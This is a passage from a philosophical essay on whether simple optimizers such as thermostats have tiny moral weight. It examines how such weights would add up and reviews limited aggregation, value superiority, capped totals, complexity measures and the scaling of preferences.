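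At the other extreme, we could count every possible combination of parts. A system with N parts has 2ᴺ combinations, so a thermostat with 40 parts has more than a trillion. If each had a billionth of a person's weight, together they would outweigh a thousand people. But a person has far more parts, so counting people the same way would make a person outweigh the thermostat again. Many combinations would also be absurd, such as half of Tomasik's brain and half of the brain of someone on the other side of the planet. Requiring the parts to be connected would exclude that one, but it would still count Tomasik's body as one individual and his body plus a cubic centimetre of air in front of his forehead as another.

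Tomasik has more hope for what he calls sentience templates. We describe the kind of processing that a certain experience involves, search for everything that carries it out, and count only the smallest systems that do. This excludes the air around a body, because the body can do the processing without it. He worries that a broad view of sentience might require about as many templates as there are combinations, and that a short list could miss much that matters.

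The agency-based view could use a single template of a measurement, a target, a comparison and an action. Each room's loop fits this template, so we count 300 optimizers. But the loop that manages a floor's energy budget acts only by changing the rooms' targets, so the smallest system that does its job includes the room loops. We then have to either count the room loops again as parts of a larger optimizer or say that the floor's goal doesn't count.

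Finally, Tomasik suggests that we stop dividing the world into individuals. We could add up some physical quantity such as kinetic energy, but he can't see why that would matter much ethically. We might use a subtler rule to assess the universe as a whole, but welfare seems to require somebody whose welfare it is. He finds no answer and keeps his rough method for now.

Someone who thinks thermostats count could instead assign the whole building a fixed moral weight and divide it among the control loops. The total would then stay the same however detailed our description of the building. But we would first need to know the building's moral weight, and a thermostat would lose some of its weight when an electrician connected it to the building's system.

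### Slicing a thermostat

Even a single control loop may be hard to count. Imagine a computer that runs on water, in which a stream in a pipe stands for 1 and an empty pipe for 0. The pipes meet at junctions whose shape determines which streams flow on. With enough junctions, this machine could run any program that an ordinary computer can. Suppose it runs a thermostat. Because every pipe and junction has some depth, we can slide a thin sheet lengthwise through the whole machine and split each stream into two thinner ones. Each half then does the same calculation as the whole did before, and nothing passes between them. If we pull the sheet out, we have one computer again.

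If every running copy counts, the sheet gives us a second thermostat without any extra water. Slicing each half again makes four, and after thirty rounds there are just over a billion. If each had a billionth of a person's moral weight, together they would match a person. We could not make that many, because the layers in a machine one metre deep would be only a few molecules thick. But it would be strange if even ten rounds of slicing made a room's temperature matter about a thousand times as much. Engineers install three identical controllers in case one fails, and we don't think the spares make the job three times as important.

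We might say instead that identical calculations count only once, so that both halves are the same thermostat. That would greatly shrink the world's total. McCarthy ascribed only three possible beliefs to his thermostat, so a billion copies with the same set point might count as three at most. But the slightest difference between the halves would make them two thermostats again, unless the count rose gradually, and then we would have to explain what a fraction of a thermostat is. This way of counting also has terrible implications for people. If three people were suffering in slightly different ways, we could reduce the number of sufferers to one by putting all three in exactly the same state, even if the mildest sufferer had to feel worse.

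Moral weight could also depend on the amount of water, so that each half had half the weight and slicing did not increase the total. But then a thermostat with thick wires would count for more than one with thin wires that did the same job.

### Contented thermostats

So far the thermostats have mostly had their goals frustrated. If satisfied goals count in favour of an outcome, additive aggregation also gives us a reason to mass-produce satisfied thermostats. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, discusses a similar case from Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker*. A breeder designs an insect, the yayfly, that spends its few adult hours in intense joy, and releases it into the sea to multiply. Schwitzgebel supposes that there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that yayflies feel anything, and that if they do, each has a millionth of the pleasure in a human life. He also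 supposes that for the cost of keeping one person alive we could produce 100 million yayflies a day, and he rounds a human life up to 100,000 days. The expected pleasure, measured in human lives, is then

1/1,000 × 100,000,000 × 100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10,000

(Schwitzgebel's post gives a thousand, but the figures multiply to ten thousand.) He invites anyone who objects to putting yayflies before people to consider that classical utilitarianism may be mistaken.

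Simulated thermostats would need even fewer resources. A program can represent a thermostat and its room by storing a temperature and a target, comparing them, and moving the temperature towards the target. At 16 bytes each, about a billion would fit in the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes, and all of them could reach their targets within seconds. If each had a billionth of a person's moral weight, together they would count as much as one person who was getting everything she wanted, and running the program on a second laptop would do as much good as adding another such person to the world.

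Many of the simple optimizers we began with, such as tic-tac-toe learners, are only programs, so a defender who excludes simulated thermostats because they heat nothing would have to exclude those too. If physical devices are required, we could put real thermostats in small insulated boxes with a heater in each. At a dollar apiece, matching one person's moral weight would cost a billion dollars, which would do far more good if we spent it on people. The expense avoids the problem only while thermostats are expensive, and a lower price would not make them matter more.

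It is also unclear whether a satisfied thermostat has a good life or just one without setbacks. As we saw, adding a constant to a learning program's rewards can make them all positive without changing what the program does. So we can't tell from the programs' behaviour whether a laptop full of them contains a billion tiny benefits or nothing good at all.

A defender could use this to deny that the laptop does any good, because a satisfied goal only avoids a loss. Creating a thermostat and keeping it at its target would then be no better than never creating it. But every real thermostat sometimes misses its target, and on this view nothing else in its existence could make up for that. Counting only what is good or bad for thermostats, it would have been slightly better never to have made any.

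## Ways to stop small weights from adding up

All these large totals come from simply adding the weights. Someone who accepts the weight of one billionth but not the totals can keep the weight and change how weights combine. Philosophers have proposed several rules that would do this, mostly to prevent many people's minor needs from outweighing one person's serious need.

### Lives against headaches

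T. M. Scanlon gave a well-known example, which Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. We can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, during a World Cup match that many people are watching. The match won't end for an hour. If we wait, his injury will get no worse, but he will go on receiving extremely painful shocks. Scanlon thought we should rescue him at once, however large the audience. (Bertram suspects that this conviction is less common outside the Harvard philosophy department.)

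Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, imagines that a vast number of people have minor headaches, which will last another hour unless we kill an innocent person. Most of us think that no number of headaches could justify the killing. Norcross argues that people who judge actions by their outcomes can't easily agree. Some number of severe mutilations is surely worse than one death, some larger number of slightly lesser injuries is worse than those mutilations, and so on through broken ankles and sprained ankles down to headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, meaning that when one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, the first is also worse than the third, then some number of headaches is worse than a death. To reject the first step, we would have to believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe. Norcross adds that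 raising a speed limit sometimes seems right, although a few more people die and everyone else gains only a little convenience.

Limited aggregation can protect the one person without ignoring numbers altogether. On this view, weaker claims can together outweigh a stronger one only if each is close enough to it in strength to be "relevant" (Mann 2026). Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, develops this view for public health. On his account, a person's claim is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. We set aside every claim that is too weak compared with the strongest competing one, then satisfy the greatest total of the claims that remain. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and philosophers,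 64 percent agreed with both judgments. Another 31 percent would save the one life in both cases, and 4 percent would help the larger group in both.

Voorhoeve gives no figure for "close enough", so suppose a claim is relevant if it is at least a thousandth as strong as its strongest competitor. A person's total setback has size 1, so a competing claim needs a strength of at least one thousandth. A thermostat's claim of one billionth is a million times too weak, so ten billion thermostats, or any larger number, can't outweigh a person. The passer-by also need not flip the switch that closes 200,000 windows, because his burden of one ten-thousandth of a unit is 100,000 times as strong as one thermostat's claim. A thermostat's claim would be relevant only against burdens of up to a millionth of a unit, or a hundredth of the effort of closing a window. It could break ties but do almost nothing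 else, which is the result that people who give thermostats a tiny weight wanted.

### Circles and small risks

With this protection, the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available. Suppose that losing a finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death, and that we can save one person from death, a thousand from paraplegia or a billion from losing a finger. On Voorhoeve's view, we should prevent the paraplegia. But if we couldn't save the one life, we should save the fingers instead. Critics ask why an option we won't take should make any difference. Voorhoeve answers that a promise can also make an option matter even if we don't take it. You may normally decline to put up an asylum seeker in your spare room. If you have promised the room to a friend, you may no longer leave it empty, but you may give it to the asylum seeker instead of the friend.

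*A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk 2024) presents a harder puzzle, which involves risk. You are on a ship with enough medicine for one of three islands. Without it, the only inhabitant of island A will die, a thousand people on B will each lose an arm, and a million people on C will each lose a finger. Limited aggregation tells you to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C, so the choices form a circle. Then fog comes down, and you are equally likely to be near A with B further off, near B with C further off, or near C with A further off. In each case the third island is out of reach, and limited aggregation favours the further of the other two. Yet each islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue whether you always go to the nearer island or always to the further one. Because going further also means a stressful delay, everyone affected would want you to go to the nearer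 island.

Kowalczyk thinks that supporters of limited aggregation will probably have to give up either the principle that you should do an act if it would be right in every situation you might be in, or the principle that you shouldn't choose something that gives everyone worse prospects. To keep the second principle, they could compare people's expected losses (the size of each loss multiplied by its probability) instead of their actual losses.

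Whether we look at expected or actual losses matters a great deal for thermostats. Suppose a policy would save 20 billion devices from a total setback but expose each of ten billion people to a one-in-a-billion chance of death. Each person's expected loss is one billionth of a death, the same as a thermostat's loss, so if we look at expected losses, the thermostats' claims are relevant. Their claims add up to 20 and the people's to 10, so we should adopt the policy, although it will kill about ten people. If we look at actual losses instead, somebody almost certainly dies, the thermostats' claims are irrelevant to that death, and we should reject the policy. Anyone who wants limited aggregation to stop thermostats' claims from outweighing people's lives therefore has to look at actual losses, and so has to accept sailing to the island that nobody wants you to choose in the fog case.

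### Sympathy for a thermostat

Voorhoeve also explains why some claims are irrelevant. We imagine ourselves in a claimant's position, caring as much about ourselves and as little about strangers as morality permits. The claim is relevant if we could then permissibly put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. Someone facing paraplegia may use his own resources to cure himself rather than save a dying stranger, but someone facing a headache may not, so the headache is irrelevant when a life is at stake.

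This test is hard to run on a thermostat, because there is no position for us to imagine being in. If that settles the matter, the thermostat's claim is irrelevant to every competing claim, including those of other thermostats, and we have no more reason to help a million thermostats than to help one. But Voorhoeve says this kind of sympathy need not involve sharing what the other wants or feels. Perhaps we should consider only what is at stake for the thermostat, which is everything it wants. A person about to lose everything she wants may surely save herself before a stranger. By that reasoning, the thermostat's claim is relevant even to a human life, and the claims of ten billion thermostats again add up to those of ten people.

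So whether limited aggregation stops small weights from adding up depends on whether we measure the thermostat's loss on our scale or on its own. Most work on limited aggregation compares people with people, though *Limited aggregation for resolving human-wildlife conflicts* extends it to animals. The choice of scale becomes important when the beings differ as much as a person and an insect.

### A species that dwarfs ours

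Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, asks whether any number of small animals could matter more than one human life. A species' welfare range is the difference between the best and worst lives its members could realistically have. Lohmar calls a species "low-welfare" if its range is smaller than ours by at least several orders of magnitude, as is plausible for many invertebrates, if they have any welfare at all. He first sets out the case for always putting a human life first:

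1. The most we can do for any individual is to raise it from the bottom of its welfare range to the top.
2. For a member of a low-welfare species, even that is tiny compared with saving a human life.
3. No number of benefits can outweigh a benefit to somebody else if each of them is tiny compared with it.
4. So no number of benefits to low-welfare species can outweigh saving a human life.

The third step, "Irrelevance of Tiny Benefits", explains why headaches can't outweigh a life, and anyone who wants to dismiss large numbers of thermostats would find it useful. But Lohmar rejects it, even assuming that some benefits are irrelevant to others.

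His reason comes from imagining a species with a welfare range so large that ours is tiny beside it. Its members might live far longer than we do or feel everything far more intensely. If tiny benefits are irrelevant, we should save one of these beings before any number of humans. Suppose that saving it does a million times as much good as the greatest benefit a human could receive, and that the same resources could instead give a billion people that greatest benefit. Helping the people would do a thousand times as much good in total, yet we would still have to save that one being.

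Robert Nozick's "utility monster" is similar, but it gains more from each resource than all of us together would. Some utilitarians might accept that we should give everything to the monster. Here even they would side with the people. Lohmar also thinks we can trust our intuition about the giant more than our intuition about insects, because self-interest hardly affects it. As far as we know, no such species exists. (He mentions that sentient AI might one day be one, but doubts that this possibility influences many people.)

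Lohmar finds it suspiciously convenient to reply that saving a human life is a large benefit in absolute terms, whereas anything we do for an insect is small. Members of the giant species would presumably set the threshold for a large benefit above anything that can happen to us. So if we dismiss thermostats only because their claims are so much smaller than ours, we have no good answer to a giant who dismisses us for the same reason.

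### Fairness, empathy and headaches

Lohmar then argues that small animals can outweigh a person. He thinks it would be unfair never to help a species, no matter how many of its members we could help or how much total good this would do. Yet if a human life always came first, we should never help small animals, because we can nearly always give our money to a charity that saves human lives. Arguably, we shouldn't even spend a minute letting a trapped bee out of the room, since enough spare minutes would let us do something significant for a human being. Lohmar compares this to saving one healthy person before any number of disabled people whose lives contain less welfare, which would obviously be unfair. By contrast, we do nothing unfair to people with headaches when we save somebody's life instead.

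His other argument appeals to empathy. An insect's greatest joy may be faint by our standards, but it is still the high point of the insect's life, and that life, however short, is all it has. Lohmar admits that the insect may be unable to see things this way, but he thinks it is enough to ask what hypothetical perspective would be appropriate for an individual with that welfare range. He concludes that it would be arrogant to treat the insect's greatest goods as irrelevant whenever ours are at stake.

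These arguments suggest comparing each benefit with the beneficiary's own welfare range:

relative size = size of the benefit ÷ welfare range of the individual

(Lohmar leaves open whether to divide by how well off the individual actually is instead.) Relieving a headache is a small benefit relative to a person's welfare, whereas saving a bee's life is a large one relative to the bee's. But relative size can't be the only test, because even if relieving a headache did as much good as saving a bee, it would be a much smaller benefit in relative terms, and we would have to save one bee rather than spare all of humanity a headache. Lohmar therefore tentatively proposes that a benefit is relevant if either its absolute size or its relative size is large enough compared with the competing benefit's. Headaches fail both tests against a human life but pass the absolute test against a bee's life.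 Bees' lives pass the relative test against ours, and ours pass it against the giant's.

Applied to thermostats, this principle lets small weights add up to large totals again. On the small-interest version of the reply, a thermostat's welfare range might be one billionth of a person's. A total setback takes up that whole range, so its relative size is 1, the largest possible. The thermostat's claim is then relevant to a human life, and a few billion such claims can outweigh that life. If a headache takes up one hundred-thousandth of a person's range, it is ten thousand times as bad as the thermostat's setback, yet no number of headaches can outweigh a life. This result is hard to believe, though it is easier to accept when the small beings are bees.

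### Beings with no point of view

One explanation is that Lohmar's arguments rely on feelings, which bees may have and thermostats lack. If a bee feels anything, it already has its joys, and we only have to imagine what it would think of them. For a thermostat, we would have to imagine the joys as well, and then we would be thinking about a different being.

*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* goes further and holds that the moral significance of what happens to an individual depends on that individual's point of view. Having a point of view requires at least some conscious states and some attitudes towards the world. A pencil has neither, so nothing that happens to it matters in this way. An unconscious thermostat has no conscious states, so on this view it has no claim at all.

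The fairness argument seems equally out of place. Hardly anyone thinks we have treated thermostats unfairly by never spending money for their sake. But people who hold the agency-based view can't just appeal to this reaction. They believe that having interests, even without feelings, is enough for moral standing, so they need to explain why it isn't enough for a claim to fair treatment.

They could propose that a claim is relevant to a vastly larger one only if the claimant has a point of view. Human lives would then count against the giant's life, and bees' lives might count against ours, but thermostats would never count against either. This answers Lohmar's challenge without favouring humans as such. But the rule is awkward for them because they deny that a being needs consciousness to count, and the rule would make consciousness decide whether its counting ever makes a practical difference.

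*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* also raises a problem for limited aggregation in general. In its example, a broadcast starts a few minutes late, so a googol people (10¹⁰⁰) have to wait, and nobody else is affected. If small losses add up whenever no larger claim competes with them, this delay is one of the worst things that could happen. But it doesn't seem to matter much. The paper concludes that either our intuitions about large numbers are unreliable, in which case we shouldn't trust them about Jones or headaches either, or what happens to different individuals never adds up.

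The paper favours the second answer, and compares moral significance to sprinting ability. If you and I are both slow runners, our abilities don't combine into something that could beat Usain Bolt. If moral significance works this way, a billion thermostats have no combined weight, and the problem disappears. The paper applies this even to very simple animals such as shrimp, arguing that a quantity that doesn't add up in one case isn't the kind that adds up.

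Denying that significance adds up would be a drastic way to deal with thermostats. As the paper concedes, a thousand deaths can seem disastrous when one does not, which suggests that significance does add up. We would also need a new theory to explain why we should build a playground where more children will use it. And a simpler explanation for our indifference to 10²⁰ cold thermostats in empty houses is that a single cold thermostat doesn't matter.

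### Strict priority

We could rank claims by the kind of being that has them rather than by their size, so that serious human interests always come before those of thermostats. Basl's rule that psychological interests always take priority works like this, and some philosophers have ranked goods in a similar way. W. D. Ross, for instance, thought it likely that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue.

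Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, prove a result that makes such rankings harder to accept. Imagine a finite series of kinds of being, from humans to thermostats, in which each kind lacks some small ability that the one before it has, as in Tomasik's thought experiment about removing capacities from a brain. If helping one human is better than helping any number of thermostats, then somewhere in the series, helping some number of one kind must be better than helping any number of the next.

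The proof needs two assumptions about the relation "at least as good as". The ranking has to be complete, so that for any two groups, helping one is at least as good as helping the other. It also has to be transitive, so that if helping X is at least as good as helping Y, and helping Y is at least as good as helping Z, then helping X is at least as good as helping Z. Slightly rearranged, the proof goes:

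1. Suppose there is no such pair of neighbours. Then whatever number of one kind we take, helping them is not better than helping every possible number of the next kind.
2. Take one human. There must be some number of the second kind, call it a₂, such that helping the human is not better than helping a₂ of them. Because the ranking is complete, helping those a₂ beings is at least as good as helping the human.
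3. By the same reasoning, there is some number a₃ of the third kind such that helping them is at least as good as helping a₂ of the second.
4. Repeat this until the end of the series. Helping some number of thermostats is at least as good as helping the group just before them.
5. Because the ranking is transitive, helping that many thermostats is at least as good as helping the one human.
6. But we assumed that helping the human was better than helping any number of thermostats. So there must be such a pair of neighbours after all.

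The series can be as gradual as we like. It might have a thousand kinds, with the 400th able to remember a smell for ten seconds and the 401st for only nine. If the break comes there, helping some number of the 400th kind, say a million, is better than helping any number of the 401st. The proof shows that there is a break, but not where it is. Strict priority therefore brings back the sharp line between nearly identical beings that many people were drawn to tiny weights to avoid.

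The break may be milder than it sounds, because it need not put a single being ahead of any number of the next kind. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an example with three objects worth 5, 3 and 2, where each further object of the same type adds half as much as the one before. If we call them a human, a mouse and a thermostat, the total worth can never exceed 10 for humans, 6 for mice and 4 for thermostats. One human, at 5, therefore outweighs any number of thermostats. But enough mice outweigh one human, and enough thermostats outweigh one mouse. Two humans, worth 7.5, outweigh any number of mice, and two mice, worth 4.5, outweigh any number of thermostats.

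In an earlier paper, *Millian Superiorities*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz say that they disagree about what to conclude. One option is to deny that a series of small steps can ever lead from one thing to another so inferior that no amount of it could make up for losing the first. We would then have to accept that enough thermostats outweigh a human. The other option is to accept that two things can differ only slightly in value even though enough of one is better than any amount of the other.

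We could also reject one of the assumptions. If we drop completeness, a similar result still holds. At some step, there is a number of one kind such that helping the next kind is never better, however many of them there are. The proof does need transitivity, and limited aggregation escapes it by violating transitivity, since its choices among the three islands form a cycle. But Norcross considers transitivity far too plausible to give up to save a conviction about headaches.

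Ordinary addition also meets a condition that the proof doesn't need: replacing one member of a group with something at least as good never makes the whole group worse. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that if we keep this condition, the break has to be of the stronger kind, where at some step a single being outweighs any number of beings of the next kind down. To keep the break mild, we have to let each extra being of the same kind add less than the last, as in the example of the human, the mouse and the thermostat.

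### Capped totals

Someone who accepts tiny weights could adopt this idea directly and put a ceiling on what thermostats can be worth together. Let n be the number of thermostats whose goals are met, w the weight of one, and C the ceiling. One simple formula is

combined value = C × nw ÷ (C + nw)

When there are few thermostats, this is almost the same as ordinary addition. As n grows, the value approaches C but never reaches it. With a weight of one billionth and a ceiling of half a person, we get:

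| Thermostats | Ordinary sum, in people | Capped total, in people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000001 | 0.000000001 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 0.33 |
| 20 billion | 20 | 0.49 |
| 10³⁰ | 10²¹ | 0.50 |

If the total weight of all thermostats is capped at half a person, no number of them can outweigh one person. Filling a laptop with a billion contented thermostats would do at most a third of the good of adding one contented person, and filling more laptops would soon add almost nothing. The cap also makes our guess about each thermostat's weight less important, since the total would stay below half a person even if that weight were one millionth. But we now have to guess the cap. Nothing about a thermostat gives us reason to set the cap at half a person rather than five thousand people, and choosing one because we like the result is no better than choosing a weight for the same reason.

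The main problem with this formula is that how much one thermostat matters depends on how many others there are. The first thermostat in the world adds its full billionth of a unit, but once 20 billion others are doing well, another adds only about 1/1,700 as much. So the passer-by has to know how many other thermostats are doing well before he can decide whether to flip the switch that closes 200,000 windows. If the 200,000 thermostats in those rooms are the only ones in existence, closing the windows does 0.0002 units of good, twice his burden, and he should do it. If 20 billion others are doing well elsewhere, closing the windows does about 0.0000001 units of good, and he can walk on, even though the 200,000 thermostats and their rooms are the same in both cases.

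Under the proposal to give thermostats a tiny weight, each one counts for its own sake. If the cold is bad for a thermostat in Norway, it is hard to see how making more thermostats in Vietnam could make that matter less. Counting each additional thermostat for less might make sense if we valued thermostats as a collection. A stamp collector cares more about her only copy of a stamp than about her twentieth, and losing the last billion thermostats would likewise be far worse than losing the first billion.

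The same approach appears in population ethics. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note that we can avoid Parfit's repugnant conclusion by capping the combined value of lives that are barely worth living. Parfit and Theodore Sider both discussed this solution, but neither endorsed it, because it has other implausible implications.

We also have to decide which beings share a ceiling. If thermostats, irons, ovens and tic-tac-toe learners each have their own ceiling of half a person, then a hundred kinds of simple optimizer could be worth nearly fifty people, and we could raise the total by inventing new kinds. A single ceiling for all of them avoids this, but we then have to decide how far it extends up the series from thermostats to humans. If humans have a ceiling too, even a very high one, then saving a village does less good the more people are living well elsewhere. If humans have no ceiling, then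 some kind of being has a ceiling while the kind just above it has none, and enough of the higher kind will outweigh any number of the lower kind.

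## Whether a line-drawing problem becomes a weighting problem

The ceiling of half a person and the weight of one billionth were both guesses. People who accept that thermostats count seem to have an advantage, because they do not have to find the first animal or machine with moral standing. But they have to say how quickly moral weight falls between a person and a thermostat, and why. A critic can say that the reply has replaced a hard problem with a harder one, because a weight function needs a number for every kind of being, while drawing a line takes only one decision.

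### Naming what matters

Simplicity is the usual explanation for a thermostat's low weight. But if *Complexity is a cop-out* is right that complexity does not matter in itself, simplicity is at most a sign that the thermostat lacks some other property, and we still need to know which one.

The essay is about people who give thermostats no moral weight. People who give them a little need to base it on a property that comes in degrees and that a thermostat has only slightly, and few properties fit that description. Comparing a measurement with a target doesn't, because a thermostat does this as completely as any animal. Learning doesn't either, because an ordinary thermostat doesn't learn at all. Feeling might come in very small amounts, as Tomasik believes, but the agency-based view can't rely on feeling.

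Someone who named the property would also have to show why it matters. The essay considers a survival instinct, a capacity for language and an evolutionary history, and its author can't see why any of them should determine whether we care about a thermostat. The most natural way to show that something matters is to look inward. I notice my own pain, and it seems obvious that it is bad. The author leans towards illusionism, roughly the view that conscious experience as we ordinarily think of it is an illusion, and worries that illusionists can't use this method. Defenders of the agency-based view have similar trouble, because nobody can find an unfelt goal by looking inward.

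It is easy to slip back into counting complexity for its own sake. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2006) says he might give "extremely tiny weight" to a thermostat's preference for a room at 22.5 degrees. He thinks a chemical bond between two atoms would matter less, because a digital thermostat also has a small computer, a display and buttons, which plausibly add moral weight. But the display is there for the owner. Suppose two thermostats control their rooms in exactly the same way, but only one has a screen. If both rooms are cold and we can close only one window, it is hard to see why the screen should affect which window we close.

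### One thermostat, five weights

If we set these doubts aside, Open Philanthropy's notes of Tomasik's conversation with Muehlhauser include several rough ways to measure complexity. We could divide a program's lines of code, or the number of steps it performs, by the number that a general AI modelled on the brain would need. We could compare insects with people by their neuron counts or the square roots of those counts. We could also list the capacities that seem relevant to welfare and count how many a being has.

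We apply all five methods to one digital thermostat. A person has about 86 billion neurons. The other figures are invented: the thermostat's program has 1,000 lines and performs 100 steps a second, and the thermostat does the work of one neuron and has three of the ten capacities on our list (sensing, having a goal, and acting on that goal). The last column shows the combined weight of 20 billion such devices.

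| Measure | Thermostat | Person or brain-like AI | Weight of one thermostat | Weight of 20 billion, in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per second | 100 | 10¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.00002 |
| Neurons | 1 | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.23 |
| Square root of neurons | 1 | 293,000 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 68,000 |
| Lines of code | 1,000 | 10⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 200,000 |
| Capacities | 3 | 10 | 0.3 | 6 billion |

The largest weight is 300 trillion times the smallest. On the first four measures, the passer-by may leave the window open, since his burden of one ten-thousandth of a unit is greater than the thermostat's claim. If we count capacities, he has to close it. Only the first two measures give the world's devices a combined weight below that of one person. The square root is also only one option. If we took the fourth root of the number of neurons, the thermostat would count for about 1/540 of a person.

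Each measure has defects. Muehlhauser imagines a computer that imitates a human brain by looking up every response in a giant table. It might perform far more steps than a brain does, but he would not care about it morally. Tomasik allows that a broad-minded view might give such tables some consideration. A programmer can make a program ten times longer without changing what it does. A thermostat has no neurons, so crediting it with one assumes that we know which part of a neuron's work matters. Counting a person's five senses separately, instead of as one capacity, would add four to her total without changing the thermostat's.

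Tomasik also mentions the "sentience quotient", which Freitas proposed in 1984:

SQ = log₁₀(I ÷ M)

Here I is the number of bits a brain processes per second and M is its mass in kilograms. A one-kilogram brain that processes 10¹³ bits per second would have a quotient of 13. A thermostat with a one-gram chip that processes 10⁹ bits per second would have a quotient of 12. Removing some plastic from the chip would raise the thermostat's quotient further, because the chip would be lighter.

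We could use our moral judgments to choose the measure. Tomasik thinks it is probably better to thwart ten million thermostats than to let one mouse shiver for 30 seconds. The square-root measure gives ten million thermostats as much weight as 34 people, so anyone who shares his judgment should reject that measure for thermostats. This is a reasonable way to test a measure, but if we choose one because it ranks ten million thermostats below a mouse, we can't then cite it as evidence that the thermostats matter less.

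### Combining several scales

Since simple measures are easy to game, Tomasik recommends using several, but then we have to combine them. Hedden and Nebel's *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (2024) discusses this problem for concepts such as democracy, which depends on voter turnout, civil liberties and much else. One difficulty is that dimensions can have different kinds of scale. Length has a ratio scale, so one plank can be twice as long as another. Temperature in Celsius has an interval scale, so we can compare differences, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. An ordinal scale only ranks things, so any numbers in the right order will do.

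Suppose a device's moral weight depends on its speed, which we can measure on a ratio scale, and its flexibility, which we can only rank. Device A handles 1,000 signals a second, and device B handles 100 but is more flexible. If we score their flexibility as 1 and 2 and multiply by speed, A gets 1,000 and B gets 200. If we instead score it as 1 and 20, which keeps the same order, B gets 2,000, more than A, though neither device has changed.

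A cleverer formula may not help. Hedden and Nebel explain a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about dimensions that fall into two or more groups, where we can't compare scores in one group with scores in another. Suppose we want a complete and transitive ranking for every possible set of scores, and it has to meet four conditions:

1. How two things rank depends only on their own scores.
2. Something that scores higher on every dimension ranks higher overall.
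3. A tiny change in the scores never overturns a clear ranking.
4. Replacing one set of numbers with an equally good set, as we did with flexibility, makes no difference.

Khmelnitskaya proved that one group of dimensions must then determine the whole ranking, and the others can't even break ties. In our example, either speed or flexibility would be irrelevant to moral weight.

Hedden and Nebel think overall rankings are still possible. One could give up the third condition and let one dimension come first, with the others breaking ties, but they find this implausible for many concepts. They prefer to reject the fourth, which they think rests on too restrictive an idea of measurement. This allows many ways of combining dimensions, and they don't recommend a particular one. So the theorem doesn't refute the view that thermostats have a tiny weight, but people who hold that view still need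 a formula for combining the dimensions.

They also need ratios, not just a ranking. Most people would rank a thermostat below a bee, but a dimension that only puts things in order isn't enough to say that a thermostat counts for a billionth of a person, or to add up 20 billion such weights.

### Putting every goal on the same scale

Preferences have no common unit, which is a problem for defenders of the agency-based view who hope to avoid these measures by looking only at what each being wants. *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* points out that we can rescale the scores we give to outcomes without changing the preferences they describe, just as we could with a learning program's rewards. If we score a cold room as 0 for the thermostat, we could score a warm one as 1 or as a million. We have to choose a scale for the thermostat and one for a person before we can add their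 satisfactions together.

The simplest choice is the zero-one rule, which sets every being's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1:

scaled satisfaction = (score − worst score) ÷ (best score − worst score)

If the thermostat's goal is either met or not, closing the window moves it from 0 to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. To do as much for a person, we would have to take her from the worst outcome she can conceive of to the best. The thermostat's one goal therefore counts as much as all her desires together.

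Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argued that this rule is the only correct one if welfare consists in getting what we want and each person's preferences have a measurable range. He reasoned that two people at the bottom of their rankings both have no preferences satisfied, so neither can have less satisfaction than the other. If we still think one of them is worse off, we must be thinking of something else, such as how much she suffers. Hausman did not argue that the rule was fair.

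Hausman also held that if we can only rank a person's outcomes, we can compare people at the very top or bottom of their rankings but nobody in between. A thermostat whose goal is either met or not is always at the top or the bottom, so the theory implies that the one in the cold room is as badly off as anyone can be.

Hausman took the rule's implausible results as a reason to reject the preference theory of welfare. Weintraub, in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* (1996), replied that he had not shown the rule to be the only way of comparing preferences. She added that if, as he assumed, a theory of welfare had to allow ethically acceptable comparisons between people, other plausible theories would also be in doubt.

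In a 2026 online discussion of Hausman's article, one participant objected that on this rule, taking a bacterium from its worst state to its best would be as good as doing the same for a human. Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences in a morally relevant sense. People who say that thermostats count because of their goals can't give that reply about thermostats.

Tomasik has a similar objection to the rule. He imagines an agent whose only possible lives are one in which it eats 62 cookies and one in which it eats 63. Under the zero-one rule, the extra cookie matters as much as the difference between a fulfilling life and many days of torture followed by death. He would therefore weight preferences by their intensity.

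Intensity is easier to understand in a being that feels something. But Tomasik also compares a decision to an election among the neurons in a brain, in which the strength of a preference depends on the margin of victory and the number of voters. By this comparison, a thermostat's preference would be unanimous but weak, because there would be only one voter. This explanation goes back to counting neurons, and we still need to know why their number matters.

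We could count desires instead, but as with a tree's interests, the thermostat's share might not be negligible. It is also unclear how many desires a person has. Tomasik points out that people seem to have infinitely many preferences they never think about, such as not being held upside down by an elephant's trunk. If all of these count, the thermostat's share shrinks to nothing. If only the desires a person is feeling now count, she may at times have just one, like the thermostat.

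Weighting beings by their bargaining power would also give the thermostat no weight. Tomasik notes that it would do the same to animals and babies, except insofar as powerful people cared about them.

### Discounting equal harms

None of these scales gives the thermostat a small positive weight without a further premise. The small-weight version of the reply assumes that the same setback matters less when it happens to a being with lesser capacities. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, asks why that should be so. He imagines a person and a dog who each stub a toe. The pains are equally bad, unexpected and immediately forgotten, and Lloyd judges that they matter equally. He agrees that a person's toothache almost certainly matters more than a mouse's, but only because it also interferes with friendships, learning and other valuable activities that mice don't have.

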